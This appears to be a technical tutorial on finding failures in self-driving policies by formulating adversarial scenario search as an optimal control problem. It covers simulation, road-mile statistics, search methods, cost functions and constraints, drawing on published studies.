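# Finding Driving Failures by Optimal Control: Scenarios That Push a Policy off Its Nominal Path

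## Testing a driving policy by searching for scenarios that make it fail

Developers of self-driving cars test their software in simulation as well as on the road, and someone has to decide what the car will meet in each simulated test. In scenario search, an optimisation algorithm makes that decision. The tester keeps the road and the car fixed and lists the features of the scene that may vary, and the algorithm looks for the variation that drives the car furthest from the path it should follow. One version of the method comes from optimal control, the branch of engineering that deals with choosing inputs to a moving system to maximise or minimise a quantity added up over time.

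The driving policy is the program under test. Many times a second, it receives observations such as camera images, laser-scanner returns and the car's speed, and outputs steering and speed commands. *A Survey on Safety-Critical Driving Scenario Generation* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual design as a chain of modules: perception locates the surrounding objects, planning picks a path among them, and control issues the commands that follow the path. An end-to-end policy instead uses a single neural network to map the camera image directly to a command. Researchers often train it by imitation, on recordings of a competent driver.

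The ego vehicle is the car the policy drives. The scenario is everything the tester sets for the drive. Ding and colleagues split it into the static environment (road shape, signs, traffic lights), the starting positions and properties of the moving objects, and the behaviour of those objects over time.

### The simulator and the closed loop

A driving simulator renders what the sensors would detect from the ego vehicle's current position and heading, and the policy turns that rendering into a command. A vehicle model, the equations for how a car responds to steering and throttle, then moves the ego vehicle forward by one time step, and the cycle repeats from the new position. In *NeuroNCAP*, a test of end-to-end policies in near-crash situations, the cycle runs until the car crashes or the scenario ends. Each complete drive is called a rollout. Much of the research on camera-based policies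 uses CARLA, an open-source simulator from 2017 that runs on the Unreal game engine and lets testers build their own scenarios.

This kind of test is closed-loop, meaning that each command changes what the policy observes next. Open-loop testing, which requires fewer resources, replays the same frames from a recorded human drive regardless of the policy's output, and compares that output with what the human did.

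The replay can hide a small steering error that would carry the car over the edge of its lane. Suppose a car with a wheelbase of 2.7 metres travels down a straight street at 10 metres a second, and the policy holds the front wheels half a degree too far to the right. Nobody scoring the frames one by one would call that a failure, and after one second the car is only about 16 centimetres off its line. But the wrong angle also turns the car, so the offset grows roughly with the square of the time. After three seconds it is almost a metre and a half, enough to put the right-hand wheels over the edge of most lanes.

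A sound policy would steer back as usual, since the camera view shifts as the car drifts. But a policy trained on good human driving has few examples of a car in the wrong place. According to *LaWanle* (2026), such a policy's errors compound once it leaves the states that the human driver visited. The loop can therefore correct the error from a bad frame or turn a small error into a crash, and a frame-by-frame score cannot distinguish the two. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists recovery, accumulating error and interaction with other road users among the things that open-loop tests cannot measure.

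*A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) concludes that a good open-loop result does not necessarily mean good driving, citing a comparison of open-loop and closed-loop measures across 45 models by Codevilla and colleagues. Newer open-loop scores, which penalise unsafe plans as well as distance from the human's path, seem to follow closed-loop results more closely. They still rank some policies in the wrong order, according to *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026).

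A test can also be only partly closed-loop. In *DriveE2E* (2025), the ego vehicle gets freshly simulated views, but the other vehicles follow recorded paths and do not react to it. Such a test catches accumulated steering error, but it can produce a collision that a real driver in the other car would have braked to avoid.

### Why road miles are too slow a test

Real roads close the loop completely, so the obvious test is to drive a great many miles and count the failures. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the RAND Corporation, worked out how many miles that would take. If $R$ is the probability of getting through one mile without a fatality, the probability of getting through $n$ miles is $R^n$. To claim the rate with confidence $C$, a fleet must drive

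$$n = \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln R}$$

miles without a death. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013, which makes $R = 1 - 1.09\times10^{-8}$. At 95% confidence the answer is 275 million miles, or about 12.5 years for 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour.

That is the easiest form of the question, because it assumes a fleet that never kills anyone. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to estimate a fatality rate of that size to within 20%, and 11 billion miles to show reliably that it is 20% safer than human drivers.

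*Generating Transferable Adversarial Simulation Scenarios for Self-Driving via Neural Rendering* (Abeysirigoonawardena, Xie and colleagues, 2023), which frames scenario search as optimal control, opens with this estimate. It cites the estimate somewhat loosely, as the distance needed to measure miles per intervention, meaning how far a car goes before a human has to take over. RAND's figure of hundreds of millions of miles is for deaths. For more common events, the same formula gives 3.9 million failure-free miles for reported injuries and 1.6 million for reported crashes. The argument against relying on road miles is therefore strong for the rarest and worst outcomes but rather weak for minor crashes.

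It is also dated. Waymo counts 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, and Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, a press report of September 2026, attributes about 50 million of them to the latest quarter. At that pace, a fleet would cover 275 million miles in under a year and a half, but the 8.8 billion would still take 44 years. Clubic notes that Waymo does not yet have enough miles to report fatal crashes separately. The company compares itself with human drivers on injuries, airbag deployments and crashes with serious injury or worse, which are common enough for a meaningful comparison.

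Even a fleet of that size is of little help in deciding whether next month's version is fit to release, because the miles accumulate after release and the software changes in the meantime. Waymo itself describes the mileage data as retrospective validation and judges readiness by other methods. Most miles are also uneventful. Ding and colleagues give the example of a child who runs into the lane after a ball. A car may drive for years without encountering this, but the developer needs to know beforehand what the car would do.

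### Ways to produce test scenarios

The oldest way to create test scenarios is to write them by hand. An engineer specifies how many cars and pedestrians there are, where they start, roughly how they move and what triggers the dangerous event. Bench2Drive, a benchmark that *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) calls the default closed-loop test for end-to-end driving, has 220 such routes, each built around one edge case. Handwritten scenarios are easy to read and repeat, and every policy can be tested on the same set. However, they are slow to write and include only the dangers that somebody thought of.

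In random sampling, the tester sets a range for each scenario parameter (the numbers that may change, such as a car's starting speed or a pedestrian's position) and draws values at random instead of writing each scenario by hand. Ding and colleagues report that Baidu placed models of vehicles and pedestrians at random to multiply its laser-scanner scenes, and that Waymo perturbed the details of reconstructed fatal crashes. Unlike a worst-case search, random sampling gives an estimate of how often the policy fails under the chosen distribution, which is the share of draws that fail. But rare failures take many draws to find, just as they take many miles to find on the road. If one draw in 10,000 causes a failure, a tester needs about 30,000 rollouts for a 95% chance of finding one. Importance sampling eases this problem by drawing dangerous cases more often and then weighting each result to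 correct for the bias, though the tester must already have some idea which cases are dangerous.

Black-box search uses the results of past rollouts to choose the next one. In Bayesian optimisation, the most common form in this field, the algorithm fits a statistical model of how the score depends on the parameters, then tries a point where the predicted score is high or very uncertain. This method needs only the outcome of each rollout, so it works on almost any system. *Generating Adversarial Self-Driving Scenarios in High-Fidelity Simulators*, an earlier project by two members of the 2023 team, used it in CARLA to alter the paths of other road users until a collision occurred. Bayesian optimisation suits a handful of parameters, but Abeysirigoonawardena and colleagues judged it computationally intractable for the thousands of colour values on an object's surface.

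A learned adversary is a neural network policy that controls another car or a pedestrian. The tester trains it by reinforcement learning, rewarding behaviour that makes the ego vehicle fail and treating the ego vehicle as part of the environment. Unlike a fixed path, the trained adversary can respond at every step to what the ego vehicle does. Researchers controlled a pedestrian on a crossing this way in adaptive stress testing, a line of work that Ding and colleagues survey. Training takes many rollouts, and an adversary rewarded only for collisions may just learn to ram the car. Some researchers therefore add a second goal that discourages unrealistic behaviour.

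Gradient-based optimal control needs more access to the system but gets more information from each rollout. It treats the whole rollout as one calculation from the scenario parameters to the ego vehicle's total deviation, and it computes the derivative of that deviation with respect to every parameter at once. These derivatives give the direction in which to shift each parameter. Estimating them by trial would take one extra rollout per parameter, so ten thousand colour values would require ten thousand extra rollouts for a single step of the search. However, the gradient method works only if the renderer, the policy and the vehicle model are all differentiable. CARLA doesn't provide derivatives of its images, so the tester has to build a differentiable surrogate for the scene, which Abeysirigoonawardena and colleagues did by training a neural renderer on photographs. A gradient also gives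 only local information, so the search can settle on a mediocre failure and miss a much worse one elsewhere.

Any search aimed at one policy produces tests fitted to that policy. In the experiments of *AdvSim* (2021), which altered the motion of surrounding vehicles, scenarios usually worked best against the driving system they were generated for. Such tests suit a developer who wants to find faults in a particular product, but they are a poor basis for ranking several products, where a fixed set of scripts is fairer.

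### A parked car that makes the policy steer wide

Suppose a camera-based policy drives well on a street where a small car is parked at the kerb, clear of the lane. The tester lets the search change only the colours of the parked car's bodywork, keeping the road, the light, the car's position and the policy fixed.

The search begins with arbitrary colours and runs a rollout. At each time step it records the cross-track error, which is the sideways distance between the ego vehicle and a reference path such as the middle of the lane, and adds these distances up. It then works out how a small change to each patch of colour would alter the total, shifts all the patches in the direction that increases it, and runs another rollout. After a few dozen rounds it returns a paint scheme and the resulting drive, which shows where the ego vehicle began to steer wide, how far it strayed and whether it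 came back.

The sum over the whole drive matters because the camera records the same paint at many sizes and angles as the ego vehicle approaches the parked car from a distance and passes it. A pattern that misleads the policy in one frame but not the next will usually add little to the total, because the policy has time to correct.

*Finding Physical Adversarial Examples for Autonomous Driving* (2020) describes a similar earlier experiment. The researchers painted patterns on the road surface in the CARLA simulator and tested the camera-only steering network that comes with it. They compared the car's positions with and without the pattern on 40 stretches of road, all of which the network could drive without a fault when the surface was plain. This selection let them attribute deviations to the pattern rather than to errors the network already made.

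The search shows that the policy's steering depends on the parked car's paint, which it should ignore because the paint changes neither the shape of the road nor the space available. Probably no one will ever park a car with that paint on it, and the search doesn't estimate how often such a car would appear. Testers would need separate tests to find out whether ordinary paint can cause similar failures.

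A tester running such a search generally starts by defining the state, the command, the parameters and the equations that carry the drive from one moment to the next. The next steps are to choose a quantity for the search to maximize, set limits that keep the scenario physically possible, and find a way to compute a gradient through hundreds of time steps without running out of memory. The first trials vary the look of roadside objects, and later ones vary the motion of other vehicles to find collisions. The tester must then ask whether random draws, scripts or black-box search would have found the same failures with the same number of rollouts. Each result needs checking before anyone retrains the policy on it, because a failure in a surrogate may not occur in the system it stands for, and no driver could have avoided some of the crashes. The hardest part is deciding what to conclude when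 a search finds nothing.

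## Writing the search as an optimal control problem

Before a computer can search for the worst paint on a parked car, the tester has to write down how one moment of the drive leads to the next and how to score the result. Abeysirigoonawardena and colleagues do this in the standard form of an optimal control problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; J(\theta)=\sum_{t=0}^{T} C(x_t)$$

subject to

$$o_t = h(x_t,\theta),\qquad u_t=\pi(o_t),\qquad x_{t+1}=f(x_t,u_t).$$

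Here $t$ is the time step and $T$ is the last one. The state $x_t$ holds the ego vehicle's position and heading. The sensor model $h$ produces the observation $o_t$ from the state and the scenario parameters $\theta$. In the 2023 study, $o_t$ is a camera image. The driving policy $\pi$ turns $o_t$ into a command $u_t$, and the vehicle model $f$ advances the vehicle's state by one time step. The cost $C$ scores each state. In the 2023 study it is the negative cross-track error, so the drive that strays furthest has the smallest $J$.

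The three constraints are the instructions the simulator follows, so every rollout satisfies them. They prevent the search from choosing a bad path directly. The search can choose only $\theta$, so any deviation has to come from the policy's steering.

### Why the policy belongs to the dynamics

In an ordinary optimal control problem about a car, the steering is the unknown. An engineer planning a lane change looks for the commands $u_0,\dots,u_T$ that give the smoothest path. In a scenario search the policy issues those commands, and the tester leaves its weights alone throughout. A given image therefore always produces the same command, and the three constraints collapse into one:

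$$x_{t+1}=f\big(x_t,\pi(h(x_t,\theta))\big)=F(x_t,\theta).$$

The function $F$ describes the car, camera and policy as a single system, and $\theta$ is the only remaining input. After three steps the state is $F(F(F(x_0,\theta),\theta),\theta)$. The same paint acts at every step, and its earlier effects carry over through the car's position.

In *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Corso, Moss and colleagues (2021) also hold the system and its environment fixed, so only disturbances can affect the outcome. *ScenePilot* (2026), a method that trains the surrounding traffic to create hard situations, likewise treats the ego vehicle's fixed policy as part of the environment's dynamics.

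Since $F$ contains the policy, a worst-case scenario is specific to one version of that policy. The state $x_t$ must contain everything that affects the next step, including any memory the policy keeps of earlier frames and the positions and speeds of any other moving vehicles. When other vehicles move, $\theta$ acts through the equations of motion, either alone or together with the camera image.

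### Two models of the car

For the tests in CARLA, the 2023 team used the simplest common model, the Dubins car, which travels at a constant speed $v$ and can only turn. With position $(p_x,p_y)$ and heading $\psi$, its equations are

$$\dot p_x=v\cos\psi,\qquad \dot p_y=v\sin\psi,\qquad \dot\psi=u,$$

where a dot means rate of change and the policy's command $u$ is the turning rate itself. For a small radio-controlled car in a real room they used Ackermann steering, in which the policy sets the angle $\delta$ of the front wheels. The position equations stay the same, and the heading follows

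$$\dot\psi=\frac{v}{L}\tan\delta,$$

with $L$ the wheelbase. (The 2023 paper uses the letter θ for heading, for wheel angle and for the scenario parameters.) In the earlier example of front wheels held half a degree off, this works out at a turn of about 1.9 degrees every second.

To get $f$, the simulator multiplies these rates by the length of a time step and adds the result to the current state. Both models leave out tyre slip and the car's mass. They also hold the speed fixed, so the policy cannot brake, and a search built on them can find bad steering but not late braking. Abeysirigoonawardena and colleagues note that any differentiable vehicle model would fit into the same equations.

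### A parameter fixed for the whole drive

An object's colours are the simplest kind of control input, because the tester sets them before the drive and they don't change during it. The 2023 team stored colour at points on a three-dimensional grid, and their model of a fire hydrant alone had about five million values, so the search needs a gradient.

Such a search finds faults in how the policy perceives a scene, but not faults that depend on timing, such as a slow response to a car that pulls out, because nothing in $\theta$ changes during the drive. An object's position is also a fixed parameter. It takes only a few numbers to specify, but the 2023 team found it much harder to optimise than colour.

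### A sequence of commands for another car

To test how the policy reacts to other traffic, the search can control another vehicle. In *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026), the control input is one other car's acceleration and steering angle at every time step. A bicycle model converts these inputs into a path. It treats each pair of wheels as a single wheel and follows much the same geometry as Ackermann steering. At ten time steps a second, an eight-second scene has 160 numbers to optimize.

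The search chooses the other car's commands, which keeps its path drivable. If the search chose positions directly, it might move the car sideways or have it jump ahead. The method also queries a surrogate of the ego vehicle's planner at several frames along the path to update the predicted reaction as the other car moves.

This input can expose a badly handled cut-in or a late response to braking. Longer drives are harder to search because, as Corso and colleagues point out, the space of possible sequences grows exponentially with the number of time steps. A fixed sequence also depends on precise timing. If a retrained policy is half a second late to the meeting point at 10 metres a second, its car is five metres short at the planned time, and the other car may cross the lane before it arrives.

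### A feedback law that reacts to the ego vehicle

A feedback law picks the other car's next command from the current positions and speeds of both cars. In a deterministic simulator with a known policy and a fixed start, it does no better than the best fixed sequence of commands, because a tester could record the commands it issued and replay them. It helps when the tester cannot predict the ego vehicle, for instance because the policy is secret or a person is driving.

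Capito, Weng and colleagues (2020), in *A Modeled Approach for Online Adversarial Test of Operational Vehicle Safety*, built such an adversary for straight multi-lane roads. It plans afresh ten times a second. Let $p_0$ and $u_0$ be the position and commands of the ego vehicle, and $p_1$ and $u_1$ those of the adversary. The worst-case planner solves

$$\min_{u_1}\max_{u_0}\;\lVert p_0(T^*)-p_1(T^*)\rVert^2 .$$

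This problem replaces the policy with an imaginary opponent who picks the $u_0$ that keeps the cars furthest apart, while the adversary picks $u_1$ to bring them together. "Capture" means that the distance between the cars falls below a chosen value $c$, and $T^*$ is the shortest time in which the adversary can force a capture against the best possible evasion.

This guarantees a capture only if the cars start close enough for their relative position and speed to lie in the backward reachable set, the set of situations from which the adversary can force a capture whatever the ego vehicle does. The calculation also relies on a linearised model of both cars, valid for small changes of heading and speed, and on assumed limits on the ego vehicle's acceleration. Capito and colleagues set these limits at 0.67 m/s² for speeding up, 1.7 m/s² for braking and 1 m/s² sideways. If the planner finds no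 forced capture within two seconds, it predicts the ego vehicle's path, usually by assuming that the vehicle will hold its current command, and moves the adversary towards that path.

Two runs in the paper show how much the outcome depends on these settings. Both began with the cars in one lane at 18 metres a second and tested the same driving policy. With $c$ at 7 metres, the adversary switched to worst-case planning after about 10 seconds, and the cars collided 2.1 seconds later. With $c$ at 12 metres, it switched two seconds earlier and no collision followed. The ego vehicle escaped by accelerating at 2.6 m/s² during a lane change, nearly four times the assumed limit. The larger $c$ also weakened the guarantee. If positions refer to the centres of the cars, two five-metre cars 12 metres apart in one lane still have seven metres between their bumpers.

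If the adversary is guaranteed to force a capture against every response within the limits, no driving within those limits could have avoided it, so the capture alone tells us little about the policy. The test is informative mainly because the limits are mild. An ordinary car can brake much harder than 1.7 m/s², so a good policy can still escape by exceeding the limits, and the tester learns whether it does. Capito and colleagues count the escape at 2.6 m/s² as safe, though aggressive. They also ran the adversary in CARLA with people driving the ego vehicle, and it provoked near-collisions with them as well.

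*ScenePilot* learns its feedback law by reinforcement learning instead of solving a game at each step. One learned policy controls all the other vehicles and is trained to favour situations that are physically possible to survive but that the policy under test cannot handle. According to Corso and colleagues, learned laws suit long drives and random environments better than explicit sequences do, because they don't require optimising each command separately. However, training is sometimes unstable.

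### A drift added to a model of traffic

None of these inputs encodes what normal behaviour looks like. *Evaluation as Evolution* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gets this information from a diffusion model, a neural network trained on recorded traffic that generates the paths of all the vehicles in a scene. The model starts from random noise and removes it in small steps until plausible paths remain. The control input is a push applied during this process.

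Let $z_s$ be the unfinished scene at denoising time $s$, which runs from $S$ (pure noise) down to 0 (finished paths). Denoising time has nothing to do with time on the road, since every $z_s$ covers the whole stretch of driving that the model is generating. The controlled process is

$$dz_s=\big(b(z_s,s)-g(s)^2\,\mathrm{score}(z_s,s)+w_s\big)\,ds+g(s)\,dB_s .$$

The first two terms in the bracket are the ordinary denoising step: $b$ is a fixed schedule, and the network's learned score points towards more likely traffic. The last term is random noise of strength $g$. The tester adds the drift $w_s$. Leaving out an optional running cost, the objective is

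$$J(w)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\Phi(z_0)+\lambda\int_0^S \tfrac12\big\lVert g(s)^{-1}w_s\big\rVert^2 ds\Big],$$

where $\Phi$ is low when the finished scene is dangerous for the ego vehicle and $\lambda$ sets the price of pushing.

The integral is the control energy, and it has an exact meaning. It equals the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the steered process and the unsteered one, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. A single step in one dimension shows why. Over a short interval $\Delta s$, the ordinary process adds Gaussian noise with variance $g^2\Delta s$. The drift shifts the mean by $w\Delta s$ and leaves the variance alone. The KL divergence between two Gaussians of equal variance is the squared shift divided by twice the variance, here

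$$\frac{(w\,\Delta s)^2}{2g^2\Delta s}=\frac{w^2}{2g^2}\,\Delta s ,$$

and adding up the steps gives the integral. A push is therefore cheap where the process is already noisy and expensive where it is nearly settled. An energy of 3 means that the steered process generates its typical output about 20 times as often as the normal traffic model would ($e^3\approx 20$). The divergence between the finished scenes can be smaller than this, but never larger.

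Guo and colleagues solve this problem only approximately. The exact drift depends on an average over all the ways the remaining denoising could go. They use the network's current best guess at the finished scene instead, and push along the gradient of two scores, one for physical and traffic-rule limits and one for danger. Only a few selected vehicles receive the danger push. Halfway through, the method also blends in a rough plan of the intended conflict. The energy formula does not count this blend because it is a jump rather than a drift, so the claim that the method strictly limits departures from real traffic is stronger than the mathematics supports.

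Their measurements show the trade-off between danger and realism. Without the blending step, the limits score alone gave a collision rate of 3.6%. The danger score alone gave 87.9%, but some vehicle left the road in 1.4% of the drives. Using both scores gave a collision rate of 51.4% and an off-road rate of 0.1%.

This input suits failures that involve several cars behaving almost normally, and it treats the ego policy as a black box. But the tester needs a trained traffic model, and any gaps in that model affect the search. If the recordings contain no wrong-way drivers, for example, the formula heavily penalizes scenarios that include one, even when the danger is real.

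### Where the formulation comes from

Control engineers looked for worst cases long before anyone tested a neural network on camera images. A controller has to cope with disturbances such as gusts, bumps and sensor noise, and one way to design it is to assume that an opponent chooses them. Capito and colleagues take their guarantee from this tradition and cite 1965 work on pursuit and evasion.

Falsification applies the same idea to a finished controller. Corso and colleagues define it as finding a sequence of disturbances that makes a system violate its specification. They also describe a planning version, in which the disturbances serve as control inputs that take the system from its starting state to a failure. Li, Kolmanovsky and Girard (2017) applied optimal control to testing car controllers in *Model-free optimal control based automotive control system falsification*. "Model-free"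 means that the method needs no equations for the system under test. A summary of their project, *Maneuver and Data Optimization for High Confidence Testing*, describes the target as time-domain specifications, which are requirements on how a signal behaves over time. *Optimal Control Based Falsification of Unknown Systems with Time Delays* (Li, Girard and Kolmanovsky, 2018) uses the control of a petrol engine's air–fuel ratio as its case study, rather than camera-based driving on a street.

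Chou, Sahin and colleagues (2018), in *Using control synthesis to generate corner cases*, applied a different tool, the controlled invariant set, to autonomous driving. From any state in such a set, some controller can keep the system inside it forever. If the set contains only safe states, a controller that starts inside it and then fails had a safe alternative, unlike in a forced capture.

*Learning to falsify automated driving vehicles with prior knowledge* (2021) covers the case where the tester cannot see the policy's code. It solves the optimisation problem using a standard car-following formula, the Intelligent Driver Model, in place of the policy. A learning agent then corrects the solution for the difference between the formula and the real system.

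*Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* (Kötz, Sjöberg and Åkesson, 2026) also learns the system's equations. The method fits a neural network to a few recorded runs, turns the network into a formula, and solves an optimal control problem for the input that most violates the specification. It then tries that input on the real system and, if the system passes, adds the run to the data and starts again. The test case was a magnet held in the air by a neural network controller, so the results carry over to driving only by analogy.

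### Local optima and the missing safety proof

A gradient search stops at a local optimum, a point where no small change to $\theta$ makes the drive worse. Corso and colleagues expect many local optima in problems of this kind, because the systems are complex and the cost is rarely convex (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point). The closed loop adds to the difficulty, because moving a parked car a few centimetres can alter one steering command, which changes every later image.

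In the 2023 study, the starting colours made a large difference to how bad a failure the search found on the right turn. Five gradient searches from different random colours reached an average total cross-track error of 4,105 in the surrogate scene, with a standard deviation of 847. On the straight road the standard deviation was only 49. When the team searched over the positions of objects, the objective varied so irregularly with position that they sampled five starting positions and ran ten gradient steps from each. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* instead spreads its search by dividing the possible attacks into a grid by type of behaviour and keeping the one in each cell that comes closest to the ego vehicle.

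Using more starting points makes the search more likely to find the most serious failure but doesn't guarantee it. If one starting point in a hundred leads to that failure, five random starts will miss it about 95% of the time. The tester also doesn't know whether the true figure is one in a hundred or one in a million.

Kötz and colleagues ran their method ten times on each of three specifications, with up to ten experiments on the real system per run. For two specifications, every run found a violation. For the third, only six of the ten runs did. A tester who had made only one of the other four runs would have had no sign that the controller was faulty.

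Each rollout gives only a lower bound on the worst deviation, but a claim of safety needs an upper bound. Formal verification can supply one by reasoning about every possible execution, but Corso and colleagues note that it often fails to scale to large systems. Unlike random sampling, a gradient search does not give an estimate of the failure rate, because each $\theta$ depends on the one before. Even if a search could guarantee the global optimum, the result would hold only for the policy version, starting position and parameters in the equations, so a search over paint could not rule out a crash caused by a pedestrian.

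## Choosing the cost and the constraints

Once the equations of motion are in place, the tester has to choose a cost, which defines what counts as a bad drive, and constraints, which limit the scenarios the search may use. The optimiser returns whatever scores highest, so a poorly chosen cost leads it to drives that nobody would call failures. It also returns failures that could never happen on a road if the constraints don't rule them out.

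### Deviation from which path

The cost $C$ in the 2023 study is the negative cross-track error, so it depends on the path from which the tester measures. Abeysirigoonawardena and colleagues describe the goal as pushing the policy off its nominal trajectory, which could mean either the path the car ought to follow or the path this policy takes when nobody interferes. They measure from the path the car ought to follow, which in the CARLA tests is the centre of the road. Even an undisturbed drive therefore scores above zero, with 1,166 on the straight road, 1,315 on the right turn and 1,448 on the left turn. An attack that reaches 1,500 on the left turn has added only 52 to the undisturbed score.

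The choice of reference can change which scenario is the worst. Suppose a policy habitually drives 0.3 metres left of the road centre. Paint that moves the car to 0.3 metres right of the centre leaves the score unchanged if the tester measures from the road centre, but counts as a 0.6-metre shift if the tester measures from the policy's own path. Paint that moves the car exactly to the centre lowers the score measured from the road centre, but raises the score measured from the policy's path even though the driving has improved.

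In one such case from the 2023 results, the team put randomly coloured objects beside the left turn in CARLA, and the total averaged 1,158, well below the undisturbed 1,448. The road centre is the better reference for testing whether the car keeps to its lane, while the policy's own path is better for testing whether something irrelevant affects the steering at all.

### Adding up the deviation

The cost also depends on how the tester combines the errors from separate moments. In a lane 3.5 metres wide, a centred car 1.8 metres wide has 0.85 metres to spare on each side, so it crosses the lane marking once it deviates by more than that. In drive A, the car runs half a metre off centre for all 50 steps. In drive B, it is two metres off centre for 10 of the 50 steps and centred for the rest.

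| Cost | Drive A | Drive B |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of deviations | 25 | 20 |
| Sum of squared deviations | 12.5 | 40 |
| Largest deviation | 0.5 | 2 |
| Deviation at the last step | 0.5 | 0 or 2 |
| Sum of the part beyond 0.85 m | 0 | 11.5 |

The plain sum ranks drive A as the worse failure, although the car never leaves its lane in that drive. In drive B the side of the car hangs 1.15 metres over the line, which on a two-way street could mean a head-on crash. Squaring the deviations ranks the drives correctly, because one step at two metres then counts as much as 16 steps at half a metre. Taking the largest deviation also ranks them correctly, but it gives a brief swerve the same score as a long one of the same size. Taking the deviation at the last step makes the score depend on when the ten bad steps occur, and drive B scores zero if the car recovers before the end.

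The measure in the last row comes closest to what a tester means by leaving the lane, but it works poorly for a gradient search. Every drive that stays inside the lane scores zero, so the gradient is zero and small changes to the paint don't affect the score. A workable compromise is to search with the sum of squares and count lane crossings afterwards.

The 2023 study searched with the plain sum. A high total could come from a long, mild drift or a short, dangerous one, and readers need the overhead plots of the car's path to tell which. For the small radio-controlled car, the team also reported whether it left the track. Some attacks on that car were very sensitive to its starting position, so the team changed the objective to cover several starting positions drawn at random around the planned one.

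### Collision costs

Cross-track error measures only sideways movement. It is zero for a policy that drives down the middle of its lane into a stopped lorry, and high for one that steers sensibly around it. When other vehicles are moving, most testers therefore search for collisions instead. But recording only whether a collision happened doesn't show how close the policy came to one, so testers use a substitute measure that varies smoothly.

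Hanselmann, Renz and colleagues (2022), in *KING*, a method that uses gradients to steer the surrounding cars, minimise a sum of three terms:

$$\mathcal C=\phi_{\text{ego}}+\lambda\,\phi_{\text{adv}}+\gamma\,\phi_{\text{road}}.$$

Let $s^0_t$ be the state of the ego vehicle at step $t$, $s^i_t$ the state of the $i$-th adversary (another car that the search controls), and $d$ the gap between the outlines of two cars. The terms are

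$$\phi_{\text{ego}}=\min_i\frac1T\sum_t d(s^0_t,s^i_t),$$

$$\phi_{\text{adv}}=-\min\Big(\min_{i\neq j,\,t} d(s^i_t,s^j_t),\;m\Big),$$

$$\phi_{\text{road}}=\sum_i\sum_t g(s^i_t).$$

The first term is the average gap between the ego vehicle and the nearest adversary. It counts only one adversary because otherwise several cars might leave their routes to converge on the ego vehicle. The second term pushes the closest pair of adversaries apart until the gap between them reaches a safety margin $m$, beyond which it has no effect. The third term uses a bell-shaped function $g$ to penalize adversaries that stray towards areas off the road. The constants $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ set the weights of the last two terms relative to the first.

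A search that minimises the average gap can rank a run with no collision above one that ends in a collision. An adversary that follows the ego vehicle four metres behind for the whole drive scores 4, while one that starts 40 metres away and closes in steadily until it hits scores about 20. Hanselmann and colleagues therefore check for collisions separately. A run succeeds, and stops, as soon as the ego vehicle's outline overlaps an adversary's. It fails if any adversary leaves the road or hits another adversary first.

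*AdvSim* looks for a wider range of bad outcomes. Its search maximises

$$\mathcal L=\ell_{\text{dev}}(q,q_h)+\sum_t \ell^{\,t}_{\text{col}}+\sum_t c^{\,t},$$

where $q$ is the path the ego vehicle plans and $q_h$ is the path the human driver took in the original recording. The first term measures the distance between the two paths, the second rises as the plan runs into other road users, and the third covers lane violations and uncomfortable driving, such as hard acceleration and jerk (sudden changes in acceleration). The *AdvSim* team tried the terms separately and together on one driving system, with these results:

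| Terms in the search | Plans that collide | Distance from human path at 5 s | Sideways acceleration (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search (original scenes) | 8.5% | 4.74 | 3.09 |
| Deviation | 14.8% | 7.06 | 3.22 |
| Collision | 30.6% | 5.31 | 3.01 |
| Rules and comfort | 9.0% | 5.30 | 3.52 |
| Deviation and collision | 32.0% | 6.63 | 3.18 |
| All three | 29.5% | 6.12 | 3.33 |

Searching with each term mostly turns up the kind of failure that term measures. A search for deviation alone gives the largest departures from the human's path but fewer than half as many collisions as a search for collisions alone. Combining the two raises the collision rate slightly, from 30.6% to 32.0%, a difference of about six of the 409 test scenes. The choice of stand-in for collision matters more. When the search simply minimised the closest distance between the cars, only 13.5% of plans collided. All these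 figures come from open-loop tests of a single five-second plan, so they count bad plans rather than crashes in a full drive.

*Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation Through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (Nie, Mei and colleagues, 2025) rewards early collisions most. If the cars collide at time $t_c$ in a scene of length $T$, the score is $10(1-t_c/T)$. If they miss, it is $e^{-0.2d}$, where $d$ is the smallest distance between their centres in metres. This rule has a small flaw similar to that of the plain sum, because a miss can score higher than a late collision. A collision in the last twentieth of the scene scores at most 0.5, while a miss with the centres three metres apart scores 0.55.

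Deviation is the better target when the search changes only things that should not affect the driving, such as the paint on a parked car. The correct path is then known, so any departure from it is a fault. A collision cost suits moving traffic, because braking or swerving may be the correct response to a car cutting in. It can still produce crashes that are the other driver's fault, which testers have to sort out after the search. Some methods use both. SEAL, a 2025 method that Nie and colleagues use for comparison, adds a predicted closeness to collision to a predicted change in the ego vehicle's behaviour, so a scenario that forces a violent swerve but no crash still gets some credit.

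### How testers enforce a limit

A tester can often rule out impossible scenarios by choosing suitable search variables, such as another car's commands instead of its positions. The tester can also limit each variable to a fixed range.

Limits that involve the whole scene, such as staying on the road, are harder to express this way. The tester can add a penalty for each violation. Penalties are easy to differentiate, but the search will accept a violation whenever it improves the rest of the score by more than the penalty. The tester can also use projection, which replaces a forbidden scenario with the nearest allowed one, or reject forbidden scenarios, which wastes the work that went into them.

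### Limits on how other cars move

A bicycle model keeps an adversary's path smooth, but it ignores tyre grip, so it can allow turns that are physically impossible at speed. *AdvSim* limits path curvature to 0.2 per metre, a circle with a radius of five metres, which is reasonable for a car turning slowly. At 15 metres a second, the same circle would require a sideways acceleration of 45 m/s², more than four times gravity. The separate limit of 3 m/s² on sideways acceleration prevents this turn by raising the smallest radius at that speed to 75 metres.

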